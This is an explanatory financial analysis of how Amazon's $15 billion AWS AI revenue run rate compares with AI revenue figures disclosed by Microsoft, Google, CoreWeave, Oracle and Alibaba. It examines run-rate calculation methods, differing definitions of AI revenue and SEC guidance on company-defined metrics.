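# How AWS's $15 billion AI run rate compares with AI revenue at Microsoft, Google and other clouds

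## What Amazon's $15 billion figure measures

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud-computing division. It rents out computers, storage, databases and software over the internet, so customers can run their systems without owning a data center. Amazon opened the business in 2006. AWS's largest rivals are Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud.

AI has given these companies two new things to sell. One is AI infrastructure, meaning the data centers, power, networks and specialized chips that customers rent to build and run AI models. Most of the chips come from Nvidia, though Amazon also designs its own, called Trainium. Building a model requires training, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal values using large amounts of text or other data. A few companies, mainly AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, do most of the large-scale training. Running the finished model to answer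 requests is called inference, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

The other product is model hosting. The customer sends requests to a ready-made model through a cloud service instead of renting chips. Customers usually pay by the token, a unit of text equal to about three-quarters of an English word. A 3,000-word contract is therefore about 4,000 tokens, and the customer pays for those and for the tokens in the model's reply. Amazon's model-hosting service, Bedrock, offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and several other developers.

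Amazon reports AWS sales each quarter as a single segment, without a separate line for AI. It first gave a figure for its AI sales on April 9, 2026, in chief executive Andy Jassy's annual letter to shareholders. Reuters (2026) called the figure the company's first disclosure of direct financial returns from AI.

### The letter and the 260-times comparison

In text published by Amazon, Jassy wrote that AWS had a revenue run rate of $58 million three years after its commercial launch. A run rate is revenue from a short recent period, scaled up to a year. "Three years into this AI wave", he wrote, AWS's AI revenue run rate was "over $15 billion in Q1 2026", nearly 260 times as large.

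The 260 in Jassy's comparison is a ratio of two sizes. Enterprise DNA (2026) mistakenly reported it as a difference in speed, with AI revenue at AWS growing roughly 260 times faster than AWS itself had grown at a comparable stage. A company with $26 billion of sales is 260 times as large as one with $100 million, but both may be growing at 5% a year. Jassy's comparison doesn't include a growth rate for either the young AWS or AWS's AI revenue, so it can't be used to work out how much faster one grew than the other.

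The misreading would be nearly right about dollars added per year if both businesses had started from nothing, since AI would then have added about 260 times as many on average. But only AWS started from nothing. Jassy dates the AI boom from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, when AWS already had a worldwide network of data centers, a very large customer base and a machine-learning service, SageMaker, on sale. The ratio shows how large AWS's AI sales have become, but it compares a new business with a new product line at an established one. The 2009 baseline also makes the ratio flattering, in a letter that GeekWire called a "data-heavy defense" of Amazon's biggest bets, which include about $200 billion of capital spending in 2026.

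### From a quarter's sales to a run rate

Jassy did not say which period's revenue he had annualized. Companies commonly use a quarter or a month. If Amazon multiplied its January to March revenue by four, $15 billion implies AI revenue of about $3.75 billion for the quarter. If it multiplied a single month's revenue, presumably March's, by twelve, the figure implies $1.25 billion for that month and, if revenue was growing, somewhat less than $3.75 billion for the quarter.

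Amazon probably calculated its $15 billion AI run rate by multiplying first-quarter revenue by four, although it has not confirmed this. It dated the figure "in Q1 2026", which suggests a quarterly basis, and it calculates the run rate for AWS as a whole the same way. Its second-quarter results reported AWS sales of $42.2 billion and an annualized run rate of $169 billion (Amazon, 2026), and its third-quarter results reported sales of $46.0 billion and a run rate of $184 billion (Amazon, 2026).

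How much the choice matters depends on how fast sales are growing. Suppose that a business grows by 6% every month, which is enough to double its sales in a year. It takes in $1.18 billion in January 2026, $1.25 billion in February and $1.325 billion in March, or about $3.75 billion for the quarter. If the same growth rate holds before and after, the business has all of the following annual figures at once:

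| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Actual sales, April 2025 to March 2026 | $11.8 billion |
| Run rate, first quarter times four | $15.0 billion |
| Run rate, March times twelve | $15.9 billion |
| Actual sales, calendar year 2026 | $19.9 billion |
| Actual sales, April 2026 to March 2027 | $23.7 billion |

The two run rates differ by about 6%, or one month's growth. If *g* is the monthly growth rate, the monthly method's result is the quarterly method's multiplied by 3(1+*g*)² / [1 + (1+*g*) + (1+*g*)²], which is close to 1+*g* when *g* is small. At ordinary rates of growth, the difference would be too small to change anyone's view of AWS.

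The gap between a run rate and actual annual sales is much larger. In the example, sales over the following twelve months exceed the quarterly run rate by 58%, but only if growth continues. If sales stayed at their March level, the next twelve months would bring in $15.9 billion, and if a large customer left, they might bring in less than either run rate. The run rate is also more than 25% above sales for the year just ended, so comparing Amazon's $15 billion with another company's revenue for a past fiscal year would make Amazon's AI business look relatively too large.

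Amazon described the run rate as "over" $15 billion, so the true figure could have been $15.1 billion or a good deal more. This matters little for a single number but more when people calculate growth from two such minimums.

### What counts as AI revenue

No accounting rule defines AI revenue, and Jassy did not define it in the letter. Directly after giving the $15 billion figure, he named the products that, in his view, draw AI customers to AWS. They are SageMaker for building models, Bedrock for inference, Trainium for cheaper inference, and Strands and AgentCore for building and running agents (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks). He also named three ready-made agents: Kiro for coding, Transform for software migration and Quick for office work.

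Jassy did not present this list as the contents of the $15 billion. It leaves out rented servers with Nvidia chips, although he wrote a few paragraphs later that virtually all AI so far had run on Nvidia hardware. An AI total for AWS that excluded those servers would be hard to make sense of.

The letter also leaves open whether the figure includes computing that AWS rents to AI labs. This could be a large part of the total, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have very large commitments to AWS. On Amazon's October 29 earnings call, Jassy said that inference makes up "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, according to Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*. The rest is most likely training. Since labs are the main buyers of large-scale training, this is indirect evidence that the figure includes computing rented to them, but it doesn't show how much. The inference share also isn't the same as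 Bedrock's share, because a lab that runs its own chatbot on rented AWS chips is buying inference too, possibly without using Bedrock.

When a customer uses an Anthropic model through Bedrock, Amazon may record the whole payment as revenue (gross reporting) or only the part it keeps (net reporting). For example, if the customer paid $100 and Amazon passed $70 on to the model's developer, the sale would add $100 to AI revenue under gross reporting but $30 under net reporting. Jassy did not say which method Amazon used for the $15 billion figure.

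Somewhat more is known about what Amazon leaves out of the figure. On its July 30 earnings call, management divided AWS into AI and "core", meaning everything else. Jassy argued that growth in AI also drives core, in remarks reproduced in a summary of the call by VectorShift, a software company. He said that two kinds of AI work run mostly on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers, rather than on AI chips. These are reinforcement learning in post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training, and the use of software tools by agents. In April, he had written that customers who expand their use of AI "consume a lot of additional non-AI services".

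Amazon thus seems to classify revenue by the product it sells rather than by the customer's purpose. When a customer's agent searches a database on an ordinary AWS server, Amazon apparently counts the payment for that server as core, even though the customer would not have made it without AI. If so, the $15 billion understates what customers spend at AWS because of AI. A competitor that included the surrounding storage, databases and CPU time could report a higher number from identical sales. The $37 billion that Microsoft reported for the same quarter also depends on which sales it counts as AI.

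### Rules on company-defined metrics

US securities regulation gives companies considerable freedom in reporting figures like this. The SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition*, issued on January 30, 2020, covers key performance indicators and other metrics that companies choose for themselves, such as monthly active users or sales per store. Run rates are generally this type of metric.

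The commission generally expects a company to define such a metric clearly, explain how it is calculated, and state why it is useful to investors and how management uses it. The company should also consider whether it must disclose the underlying estimates and assumptions to keep the metric from being misleading. If it later changes its method, it should consider explaining the change, the reasons for it and its effects. WilmerHale's *SEC Provides Guidance on Disclosure of Key Performance Indicators and Metrics* (2020) sets out steps for companies and their audit committees. The first is to check whether an existing disclosure framework governs the metric, in which case the company must apply that framework in full.

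The April figure does not meet the first of those expectations, because Jassy gave neither a definition nor a method. This omission is not a violation. The guidance interprets existing requirements and, as Moss Adams' *SEC Issues Guidance on Key Performance Indicators and Metrics* (2020) points out, does not change them. It also covers only metrics in the section of SEC filings where management discusses the company's financial condition and results, as Mayer Brown's *SEC Issues MD&A Guidance* (2020) explains, and the April figure appeared in a letter to shareholders. The general prohibition on misleading investors still applies to the letter, so Amazon could not lawfully have invented the $15 billion, but it had wide discretion over what to include in it.

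### Why the chips figure does not add to the AI figure

In the April letter, Jassy also put the annual run rate of Amazon's chips business at more than $20 billion, with triple-digit percentage growth. This figure can't meaningfully be added to the $15 billion AI figure, because the two overlap and much of the chips figure need not be AI revenue. The $35 billion total is close to Microsoft's $37 billion but not comparable to it.

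Jassy's chips figure covers three products. Trainium is the AI chip. Graviton is a CPU that AWS customers use for websites, databases and other everyday computing, as well as for work connected with AI. Nitro is the networking hardware inside AWS servers. Jassy wrote that Amazon earned money from its chips only through EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud), the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, so AWS's sales already included all of the chips revenue.

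When a customer rents a Trainium server, the payment counts as chips revenue and, on any sensible definition, as AI revenue, so adding the chips and AI figures counts it twice. Bedrock may add to the overlap because it runs most of its inference on Trainium. Rent for a Graviton server hosting an online shop, by contrast, counts as both chips and core revenue. Amazon has not published how the $20 billion divides among the three products, so nobody outside the company can subtract the overlap to get an accurate total.

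Jassy also estimated that the chips business would have a run rate of about $50 billion a year if it were a separate company selling this year's output to AWS and outside buyers. Most of that revenue is hypothetical. Part of it may become real, since Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the October call. Some chip sales might then no longer pass through EC2, which would change the overlap.

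The growth of the chips figure is uncertain for a different reason. Reuters described the $20 billion as double the $10 billion Amazon had reported earlier in the year. A doubling within a few months is possible, but both numbers are minimums. They may also cover different products, since Reuters mentioned only Graviton and Trainium, while Jassy also included Nitro. If the earlier figure left Nitro out, part of the increase came from adding it.

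### AI as a share of AWS

In April, CP24 (2026) put AWS's AI run rate of $15 billion at roughly 10% of its total run rate of $142 billion. The AI figure is based on the first quarter of 2026, but the total is from the last quarter of 2025. Dividing the two gives 10.6%, which slightly overstates AI's share because AWS is growing and the total is a quarter out of date.

Amazon (2026) reported first-quarter AWS revenue of $37.6 billion, or $150.4 billion a year. Against that same-quarter revenue, the AI share is 10.0%. If the $15 billion was March's AI revenue times twelve, annualized AI revenue for the whole quarter was a little lower, and with the 6% monthly growth of the earlier example the share drops to 9.4%. "Roughly 10%" therefore holds up, though mostly by luck, because AWS's total sales grew by only about 6% between the two mismatched quarters.

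### Later figures

Amazon has updated the number once, on July 30, 2026, when it reported with its second-quarter results that AWS's AI business had passed a run rate of $25 billion and was growing by triple-digit percentages year over year. The chips business had separately passed $25 billion. The two figures match by coincidence, and the revenue they cover still overlaps.

If the $25 billion run rate is one quarter's revenue multiplied by four, AWS's AI revenue was about $6.25 billion between April and June, or 14.8% of its sales, up from about 10% a quarter earlier. If the two run rates were exactly $15 billion and $25 billion, AI revenue grew by two-thirds in three months and supplied about $2.5 billion of the $4.6 billion that AWS added over the previous quarter. Both results are uncertain because the run rates are minimums. If the April figure was really $17 billion, for example, growth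 to $25 billion would have been 47%. The method of calculation also matters when growth is this fast. Sales that rise by two-thirds in a quarter grow almost 19% a month, so a run rate based on the last month would be about 17% higher than one based on the whole quarter.

In the July figures, Amazon's total sales were up $32.9 billion from a year earlier. AI revenue was $6.25 billion and had at least doubled over the year, so it can account for between $3.1 billion and $6.25 billion of the increase, or about 10% to 19%. Chips revenue cannot simply be added to that, because the two businesses overlap. Axios' *Amazon revenue soars as AI investments pay off* (2026) therefore went further than the figures support when it attributed much of the increase to the AI and chips businesses.

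Amazon gave a few more details about AI in July but did not define what it counts as AI. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy told analysts AI was "a little bit ahead" of the path that profit margins in the core cloud business had followed at a similar stage. He gave no margin figure for AI, and margins, like revenue, depend on what a company counts.

Jassy's statement in the October results release gives AWS's overall run rate as $184 billion and forecasts growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, but it doesn't include an AI run rate. Millward and 鲍 report many other numbers from that day's call, including a nearly seventeenfold rise over the year in the tokens that Bedrock processed, but neither gives a new AI total. The July figure of more than $25 billion therefore appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. Dividing it by the $184 billion would repeat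 the mismatch of April, and the July figure is also a quarter old and was growing quickly when Amazon last reported it.

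## How Microsoft and Google report AI revenue

Microsoft and Google both gave investors figures on AI revenue on April 29, 2026, twenty days after Jassy's letter. Microsoft (2026) said in its results release that its AI business had passed an annual revenue run rate of $37 billion, up 123% from a year earlier. Google said that revenue from products built on its generative AI models had grown by nearly 800%, but did not give a dollar figure.

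How AWS compares with these figures depends on what each company counts as AI revenue. Taken at face value, Amazon's $15 billion makes AWS's AI business look less than half the size of Microsoft's and as if it is growing much more slowly than Google's.

### Microsoft's figure since 2024

On October 30, 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts that the company's AI business was on track to pass a $10 billion run rate in the following quarter (Microsoft, 2024). On January 29, 2025, he put the run rate above $13 billion, up 175% from a year earlier, and chief financial officer Amy Hood said this was above expectations (Microsoft, 2025). The growth rates announced in January 2025 and April 2026 also imply run rates for the same quarters a year earlier.

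| Quarter ended | AI run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | about $4.7 billion | implied by 175% growth |
| December 2024 | more than $13 billion | stated in January 2025 |
| March 2025 | about $16.6 billion | implied by 123% growth |
| March 2026 | more than $37 billion | stated in April 2026 |

These numbers are consistent. Growth of 175% a year is about 29% a quarter, and one more quarter at that pace would take $13 billion to $16.7 billion, almost exactly the March 2025 level implied by the later announcement. If Microsoft had widened its definition after January 2025 and applied the new one to both years, the March 2025 figure would probably be above that trend. A change applied only to the 2026 figure wouldn't show up in this comparison, but it would make the 123% growth figure misleading.

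Microsoft, like Amazon, did not say whether it annualized a quarter or a month of revenue. On the April call (Microsoft, 2026), Hood said only that the run rate had passed $37 billion "this quarter". Nadella used the abbreviation ARR, which often stands for annual recurring revenue, a measure that suits subscriptions better than cloud computing billed by use. If the figure is one quarter's revenue times four, Microsoft's AI sales were about $9.25 billion between January and March, or 11% of its $82.9 billion in revenue.

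The $37 billion appears to be Microsoft's latest total. Nadella and Hood gave no new AI run rate in their prepared remarks for the July 29 call (Microsoft, 2026). They reported more than 30 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Excel and other office programs, up from more than 20 million in April. Revenue from GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, rose by over 60% in a quarter. Microsoft's AI total has almost certainly grown since March, but these details are not enough to calculate the new total.

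The executives' statements and business highlights in Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release of October 28 still contain no AI total. They introduce a reporting category called "Agents and Infra", with quarterly revenue of $76.8 billion, but it is far broader than AI because it includes Microsoft 365 subscriptions and all of Azure. On the earnings call, Nadella talked about growth in usage-based billing for Copilot, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026).

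The companies' latest figures don't compare well because Microsoft's is for March and Amazon's is for June. For the March quarter, Microsoft's $37 billion was about 2.5 times Amazon's $15 billion. Microsoft's March figure is only about 1.5 times the $25 billion that Amazon gave in July, but that comparison includes three more months of growth for AWS.

### What Microsoft counts as AI

Microsoft used the phrase "AI business" in April without defining it. Its executives came closest to a definition in October 2024, when an analyst asked which products would bring in revenue as customers started using AI models at scale. Hood described "the $10 billion across inference and our apps". Nadella said the revenue was all inference and that demand came from large organizations or from Microsoft's own products, "like GitHub Copilot or M365 Copilot". He added that Microsoft turned away customers who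 wanted to rent bare AI chips for training.

By their account, the total includes both payments for running models in the cloud and payments for Microsoft's own AI software. Hood confirmed this three months later, when an analyst asked why AI revenue had come in so far above expectations. According to Microsoft's transcript, she named Azure's AI services and Copilot as the biggest contributors to the excess.

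At a conference in December 2024, an analyst from the bank UBS told Judson Althoff, Microsoft's chief commercial officer, that Azure AI services were obviously not the only part of the $10 billion and that the two Copilots were critical to it. Microsoft's transcript, *UBS Global Technology Conference* (2024), shows that Althoff went on to discuss Copilot without confirming or disputing this description, so the exchange doesn't confirm what the figure includes. The investment firm BOND later published a longer list of products that also included the Copilot for Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software. It said only that Microsoft's AI revenue "likely" included these products and noted that the company gave no detailed breakdown.

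The total probably includes only part of the revenue from GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, because Nadella named GitHub Copilot rather than GitHub as a whole. Microsoft put GitHub's run rate at $2 billion in July 2024, with Copilot responsible for over 40% of that year's growth. Much of GitHub's revenue at that time came from ordinary code hosting rather than AI.

Whether the $37 billion includes sales to OpenAI is the hardest question to settle from Microsoft's own statements. Nadella said in April 2026 that OpenAI was a large customer for AI chips and other computing, and Hood said that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030. Neither said that these payments were part of the $37 billion. Leaving out the computing would be very odd, since ChatGPT runs largely on the kind of inference that Hood included in 2024. Outside accounts assume that OpenAI's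 payments count. The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends on OpenAI for 70 percent* reports Bloomberg's estimate of OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue, and The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming* describes the payments as a mix of computing charges, model-building costs and shared revenue.

That mixture is somewhat at odds with Nadella's 2024 description of the $10 billion as "all inference". OpenAI used Microsoft's data centers both to train its models and to run them. If the revenue was all inference, Microsoft either left OpenAI's training costs out of the $10 billion or treated them differently from training by other customers. Nadella may also have been speaking loosely. His remark is two years old, so it can't establish that the $37 billion excludes training.

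Under an agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft also receives a share of what OpenAI's customers pay, wherever the model runs. This revenue share isn't a sale of computing, so if Microsoft counts it as AI revenue, part of the $37 billion is a poor measure of how much computing Microsoft sells.

Some other products are harder to classify. In April, Nadella said that LinkedIn's AI agents for recruiters had passed a run rate of $450 million, and that revenue from Cosmos DB, a database, had grown by 50% because of AI applications. Recruiting software that runs on a model would fit Hood's "apps", but a database would fit only if Microsoft counted the ordinary computing that AI customers use. Amazon apparently counts revenue from that computing in its core business. Microsoft also separates AI from non-AI services within Azure, but it has not said which category includes databases.

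Bundles will make Microsoft's next AI revenue total harder to interpret. E7, which reached customers after the March quarter, combines Copilot with an existing office suite, security software and tools for managing agents for a single price. Microsoft must decide how much of that price to count as AI revenue. Counting all of it would raise the total sharply, even if customers had already been buying most of the package's contents.

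### Why subscriptions make the figure broader

Suppose an accounting firm pays $30 a month for an employee's AI assistant, and running the model behind it costs $10 in computing. If Microsoft makes the assistant, it can count the full $30 as AI revenue. If an independent software company makes it and runs it on AWS, Amazon counts only the $10 that the software company pays for computing. Microsoft's AI revenue is three times Amazon's for the same service because Microsoft also sells the finished product.

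AWS also has finished products, including its Kiro coding agent and Quick office assistant. But Microsoft sells Copilot to customers who already use its office programs, and its seat count shows that this is a large business. Comparing Microsoft with AWS therefore requires knowing how much of Microsoft's $37 billion comes from software.

AI services made up about 16% of Azure's revenue in the December quarter of 2024, according to a rough estimate from Microsoft's growth figures. Microsoft reported that Azure's revenue grew by 31% from a year earlier, with AI services contributing 13 percentage points, and that AI services themselves grew by 157%. If Azure's revenue a year earlier is set to 100, AI services added 13, which was 157% of their starting level. They therefore grew from about 8.3 to 21.3, while Azure as a whole grew to 131.

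Converting that share into dollars requires Azure's total revenue. In July 2026 Microsoft said Azure's revenue for the year just ended was above $100 billion, up 41%, which implies at least $71 billion the year before. If the December 2024 quarter contributed about $17 billion of that, AI services brought in roughly $2.8 billion, an annual rate of $11 billion. That is about 85% of the $13 billion AI total, leaving perhaps $2 billion a year for software and everything else. The estimate relies on rounded growth rates and on two totals that Microsoft gave as minimums, but it suggests that cloud services brought in the large majority of Microsoft's AI revenue at that point.

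The same calculation isn't possible for the March 2026 quarter. For the March 2025 quarter, Microsoft attributed 16 of Azure's 33 percentage points of growth to AI services. A year later, in the corresponding passage, Microsoft attributed Azure's 40% growth to "demand for services across the platform" and gave no separate figure for AI.

Microsoft's figure includes software subscriptions as well as cloud revenue, but most of its lead over AWS in that quarter probably came from the cloud, including whatever OpenAI paid. If Microsoft collected an average of $20 a month on each of its 20 million Copilot seats, they would bring in $4.8 billion a year, or 13% of the $37 billion. For Copilot seats alone to account for the $22 billion difference between Microsoft and AWS, each would have to bring in about $92 a month. GitHub Copilot and other software add something to the total, but probably not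 enough to change this conclusion.

Microsoft's software and cloud revenue are also becoming harder to separate. Microsoft is moving its assistants from a fixed price per user to a fixed price plus usage charges. GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, switched in June 2026, and Hood said in July that its higher-than-expected usage had helped Azure's results. Azure's reported growth therefore includes some revenue from GitHub Copilot, so comparing AWS with Azure instead of with the $37 billion figure still includes some AI software on Microsoft's side.

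### Amazon and Microsoft a year apart

Microsoft's AI run rate was about $16.6 billion ($37 billion divided by 2.23) in the March 2025 quarter. Amazon's was more than $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about 10% lower. On the simplest reading, AWS was a little more than a year behind Microsoft in AI revenue.

On the same reading, AWS then caught up somewhat. If Microsoft's run rate grew steadily from $16.6 billion to $37 billion, it rose by about 22% a quarter and reached roughly $25 billion in the September 2025 quarter. Amazon passed $25 billion three quarters later, in the June 2026 quarter. This estimate assumes Microsoft grew smoothly, but AI revenue at a large cloud can jump when a new data center opens or a big contract starts.

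The differences in definition weaken this reading, and they don't all favor the same company. Removing software from Microsoft's figure would shorten the lag. If cloud services still made up 85% of Microsoft's AI revenue in March 2025, they had a run rate of about $14 billion, slightly below what Amazon reported a year later. Removing any revenue share from OpenAI would shorten the lag further.

Differences in how the companies count training could have the opposite effect. Jassy said inference makes up well over half of AWS's AI revenue, so training could still account for a substantial amount. If Microsoft still excluded most training from its total, as Nadella's 2024 description suggests, a consistent definition would raise Microsoft's figure or lower Amazon's, and Amazon's lag would be longer than a year.

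How the companies account for resold models could also affect both totals. In April 2026, Hood said Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, and Nadella said Microsoft has royalty-free access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. If Microsoft had previously subtracted OpenAI's share before reporting revenue, the new terms would increase its AI revenue even if customers paid no more. If it had counted that share as a cost, the new terms would reduce its costs without changing its revenue. Neither executive said which method Microsoft used, and Amazon's method for Bedrock is also unknown.

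Based on the two published numbers, the lag is thus about a year. That estimate is less reliable for the cloud businesses themselves, because plausible corrections for software or training could each change it by several months.

### Google's growth of nearly 800%

An increase of 800% means revenue reached about nine times its earlier level. Google did not give the starting revenue, so growth from $100 million to $900 million in a quarter would fit its statement, as would growth from $900 million to $8.1 billion.

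Google's description is also narrower than Amazon's or Microsoft's. It covers products built on Google's own generative AI models, such as Gemini. On a plain reading, it leaves out revenue from AI labs that rent Google's TPU chips, or Nvidia chips in Google's data centers, to run their own models. It also leaves out revenue from other developers' models that Google hosts, including Anthropic's.

The same definition would make the other two companies' figures much smaller. At AWS, it would exclude rented Trainium servers and everything Bedrock earns from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. At Microsoft, it would exclude the computing sold to OpenAI and perhaps most of Copilot, since many Copilot features use OpenAI's models. Google's growth rate therefore doesn't show that its AI business as a whole was growing faster than AWS's or Microsoft's.

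Google Cloud's total revenue puts a limit on the undisclosed revenue from products built on Google's models. The total rose by about $7.7 billion over the year, from roughly $12.3 billion to $20.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue from these products grew to nine times its year-earlier level, so if they accounted for the whole increase, $7.7 billion would be eight times what they earned a year earlier. They would then have earned about $0.96 billion in the year-earlier quarter and about $8.7 billion in the latest one, or $35 billion a year.

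This is a ceiling only if nothing else in Google Cloud shrank and all the AI revenue belongs to Google Cloud. If other revenue had fallen by $500 million, the AI products could have added $8.2 billion, and the ceiling would be about $37 billion a year. Google also sells Gemini subscriptions to consumers, which it reports outside Google Cloud. If the 800% figure includes those subscriptions, Google Cloud's growth doesn't limit that part of the revenue.

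The ceiling depends little on the 800% figure. If the products had grown by 400%, the same reasoning would give a ceiling of $9.6 billion a quarter, only 11% higher. Google Cloud's growth determines nearly all of the limit, so the ceiling is the most these products could have brought in and not an estimate of their likely revenue.

Estimating a more realistic range requires assuming a growth rate, *h*, for the rest of Google Cloud, which includes rented AI chips, hosted models from other developers, databases and office software. Then 8*x* + *h*(12.3 − *x*) = 7.7, with amounts in billions of dollars, and *x* varies widely depending on *h*.

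| Growth in the rest of Google Cloud | AI product revenue in the quarter | Annual run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $8.7 billion | $35 billion |
| 10% | $7.4 billion | $29 billion |
| 20% | $6.0 billion | $24 billion |
| 30% | $4.7 billion | $19 billion |
| 40% | $3.3 billion | $13 billion |
| 50% | $1.9 billion | $7 billion |

Google's own-model products match Amazon's $15 billion if the rest of Google Cloud grew by about 37%. That is possible, because the rest includes AI chips and other labs' models, which were both in heavy demand. The ceiling assumes the rest didn't grow at all, which is much less likely. Google's own-model products could therefore have been larger or smaller than AWS's AI business in that quarter. Even an exact figure for them would leave out AI chips and other labs' models, two of the main things AWS sells.

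### The three disclosures

Amazon and Microsoft both reported an AI run rate for the same quarter, although Microsoft's covers a wider range of products. Google's figure uses a different unit and has a narrower scope, so it can't be ranked with the other two. In the table, "included" is based on the companies' descriptions, because none of the three announcements listed everything its figure covers.

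| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 9, 2026 | April 29, 2026 | April 29, 2026 |
| Period | First quarter of 2026 | Quarter ended March 31, 2026 | First quarter of 2026, against a year earlier |
| Unit | Run rate, more than $15 billion | Run rate, more than $37 billion | Growth, nearly 800% |
| Included | AI services at AWS, covering inference and probably training | Azure AI services, Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot; almost certainly computing for OpenAI | Products built on Google's own generative AI models |
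| Unknown | Sales to AI labs; gross or net reporting of Bedrock sales; whether Amazon annualized a quarter or a month | OpenAI's revenue share; training; split between cloud and software; treatment of bundles; whether Microsoft annualized a quarter or a month | Starting revenue in dollars; whether consumer subscriptions count; how much of a mixed product counts |

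## AI revenue at Oracle, CoreWeave and Alibaba

Three smaller cloud companies publish figures that avoid some of the problems with Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, sells almost only AI computing, so its total revenue is close to its AI revenue. Oracle, long known for database software, reports its cloud infrastructure revenue every quarter and has described how fast the AI part is growing. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, publishes its cloud business's AI revenue in yuan. All three figures mainly cover cloud services rather than office software, so they resemble AWS's figure more than Microsoft's.

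### CoreWeave's total revenue

CoreWeave's revenue was $2.08 billion between January and March 2026, up from $982 million a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *CoreWeave revenue, loss grows in Q1 2026*. Multiplying that by four gives an annual run rate of $8.3 billion, about 55% of AWS's $15 billion AI run rate for the same quarter.

The comparison slightly overstates how much computing AWS rents out, because AWS also sells finished AI software. CoreWeave has begun to sell inference as a service, but it still mostly rents out computing capacity.

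CoreWeave's revenue rose to $2.58 billion in the second quarter, as Gerut reported in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (2026), and to $3.66 billion in the third, 168% more than a year earlier. The third-quarter figure is equivalent to $14.6 billion a year, just below the AI run rate Amazon reported for AWS two quarters before. CoreWeave expects revenue of $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion for 2026. Subtracting the first three quarters leaves $4.7 billion to $5.0 billion for the fourth, which would be a run rate of $19 billion to $20 billion.

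CoreWeave grew 24% in the second quarter and 42% in the third. Chief executive Michael Intrator said in August that near-term capacity was "effectively sold out", so demand probably doesn't explain the difference. When its capacity is sold out, CoreWeave can only sell more by opening more data centers, so its revenue depends heavily on construction schedules.

CoreWeave's expansion is also expensive. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reports net interest of $846 million for the third quarter, or 23% of revenue. It puts planned capital expenditure for 2026 at $37 billion to $39 billion, almost three times the year's expected revenue. CoreWeave has since ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026). Its growth is more exposed than AWS's to lenders losing confidence, because AWS can draw on the profits of a much larger company.

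### The AI part of Oracle's cloud

Oracle reported cloud infrastructure revenue of $4.9 billion for the quarter that ended on February 28, 2026, the closest of its quarters to January to March. That was up 84% from a year earlier and makes an annual run rate of $19.6 billion. The run rate is higher than Amazon's $15 billion, but it includes databases, storage and ordinary servers, most of which Amazon apparently leaves out of its AI figure.

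CIO Dive reported that Oracle's AI infrastructure revenue more than tripled over the same year. Like Google's 800%, this is a growth rate without a dollar amount, but Oracle's infrastructure business is small enough that the rate usefully limits what the amount could be.

Infrastructure revenue grew 84% to $4.9 billion, a rise of $2.24 billion from about $2.66 billion a year earlier. If AI revenue was *x* a year earlier, tripling added 2*x*. If the rest of the business didn't shrink, 2*x* can't be more than $2.24 billion, so AI revenue in the latest quarter, 3*x*, was at most about $3.4 billion, or a run rate of $13.4 billion. If AI revenue more than tripled, the limit is lower, because a larger share of that revenue would have to come from the $2.24 billion increase.

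A more likely estimate allows for growth in the rest of the infrastructure business. Cloud database revenue, which is part of it, grew by 35%. If everything other than AI grew at that rate, then 2*x* + 0.35(2.66 − *x*) = 2.24, where *x* is AI revenue in the same quarter a year earlier, in billions of dollars. This puts AI revenue at about $2.4 billion for the latest quarter, or $9.5 billion a year. Oracle's AI business was therefore almost certainly smaller than AWS's, and probably about two-thirds its size.

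Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue reached $7.4 billion in the quarter that ended in August, up 121%, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. That is $29.6 billion a year. If the non-AI part kept growing at 35% a year, AI accounted for about $4.5 billion of the quarter's revenue, or $18 billion a year. If non-AI revenue didn't fall after February, the February limit implies that AI revenue was at most $23 billion a year.

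Oracle's revenue may also understate how much computing it runs. In some of its large AI contracts, customers buy the chips and Oracle operates them, while in others customers pay for the chips in advance. Oracle put these portions of its large contracts at $75 billion in total. A customer that brings its own chips presumably pays less per hour of computing than one that rents Amazon's, so the same data center could bring in less revenue at Oracle than at AWS.

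### Alibaba's published AI revenue

Alibaba (2026) reported AI-related product revenue of 8.97 billion yuan for January to March 2026, about $1.3 billion at the exchange rate in its release. It put the annualized figure at more than 35.8 billion yuan, or about $5.2 billion. Alibaba evidently multiplied the quarter's revenue by four, which gives 35.88 billion yuan. Amazon probably calculated its run rate the same way, but it didn't state its method.

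On that basis, Alibaba's AI cloud business was about a third the size of AWS's. Alibaba said AI products made up 30% of its cloud revenue from external customers, which implies that its AI total covers only outside sales. That total would leave out the computing Alibaba's own researchers use to train its Qwen models, whereas Amazon records a sale when Anthropic trains a model on AWS. If Qwen were an independent company renting the same servers, Alibaba would report much higher AI revenue.

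Alibaba's AI revenue rose to 12.38 billion yuan in the June quarter, according to its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), and to 17.92 billion yuan in the September quarter, according to *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报. It doubled in six months. At the exchange rate in the June release, the latest run rate is about $10.6 billion. Exchange rates explain little of the increase, because the yuan rose by less than 2% against the dollar between the March and June releases.

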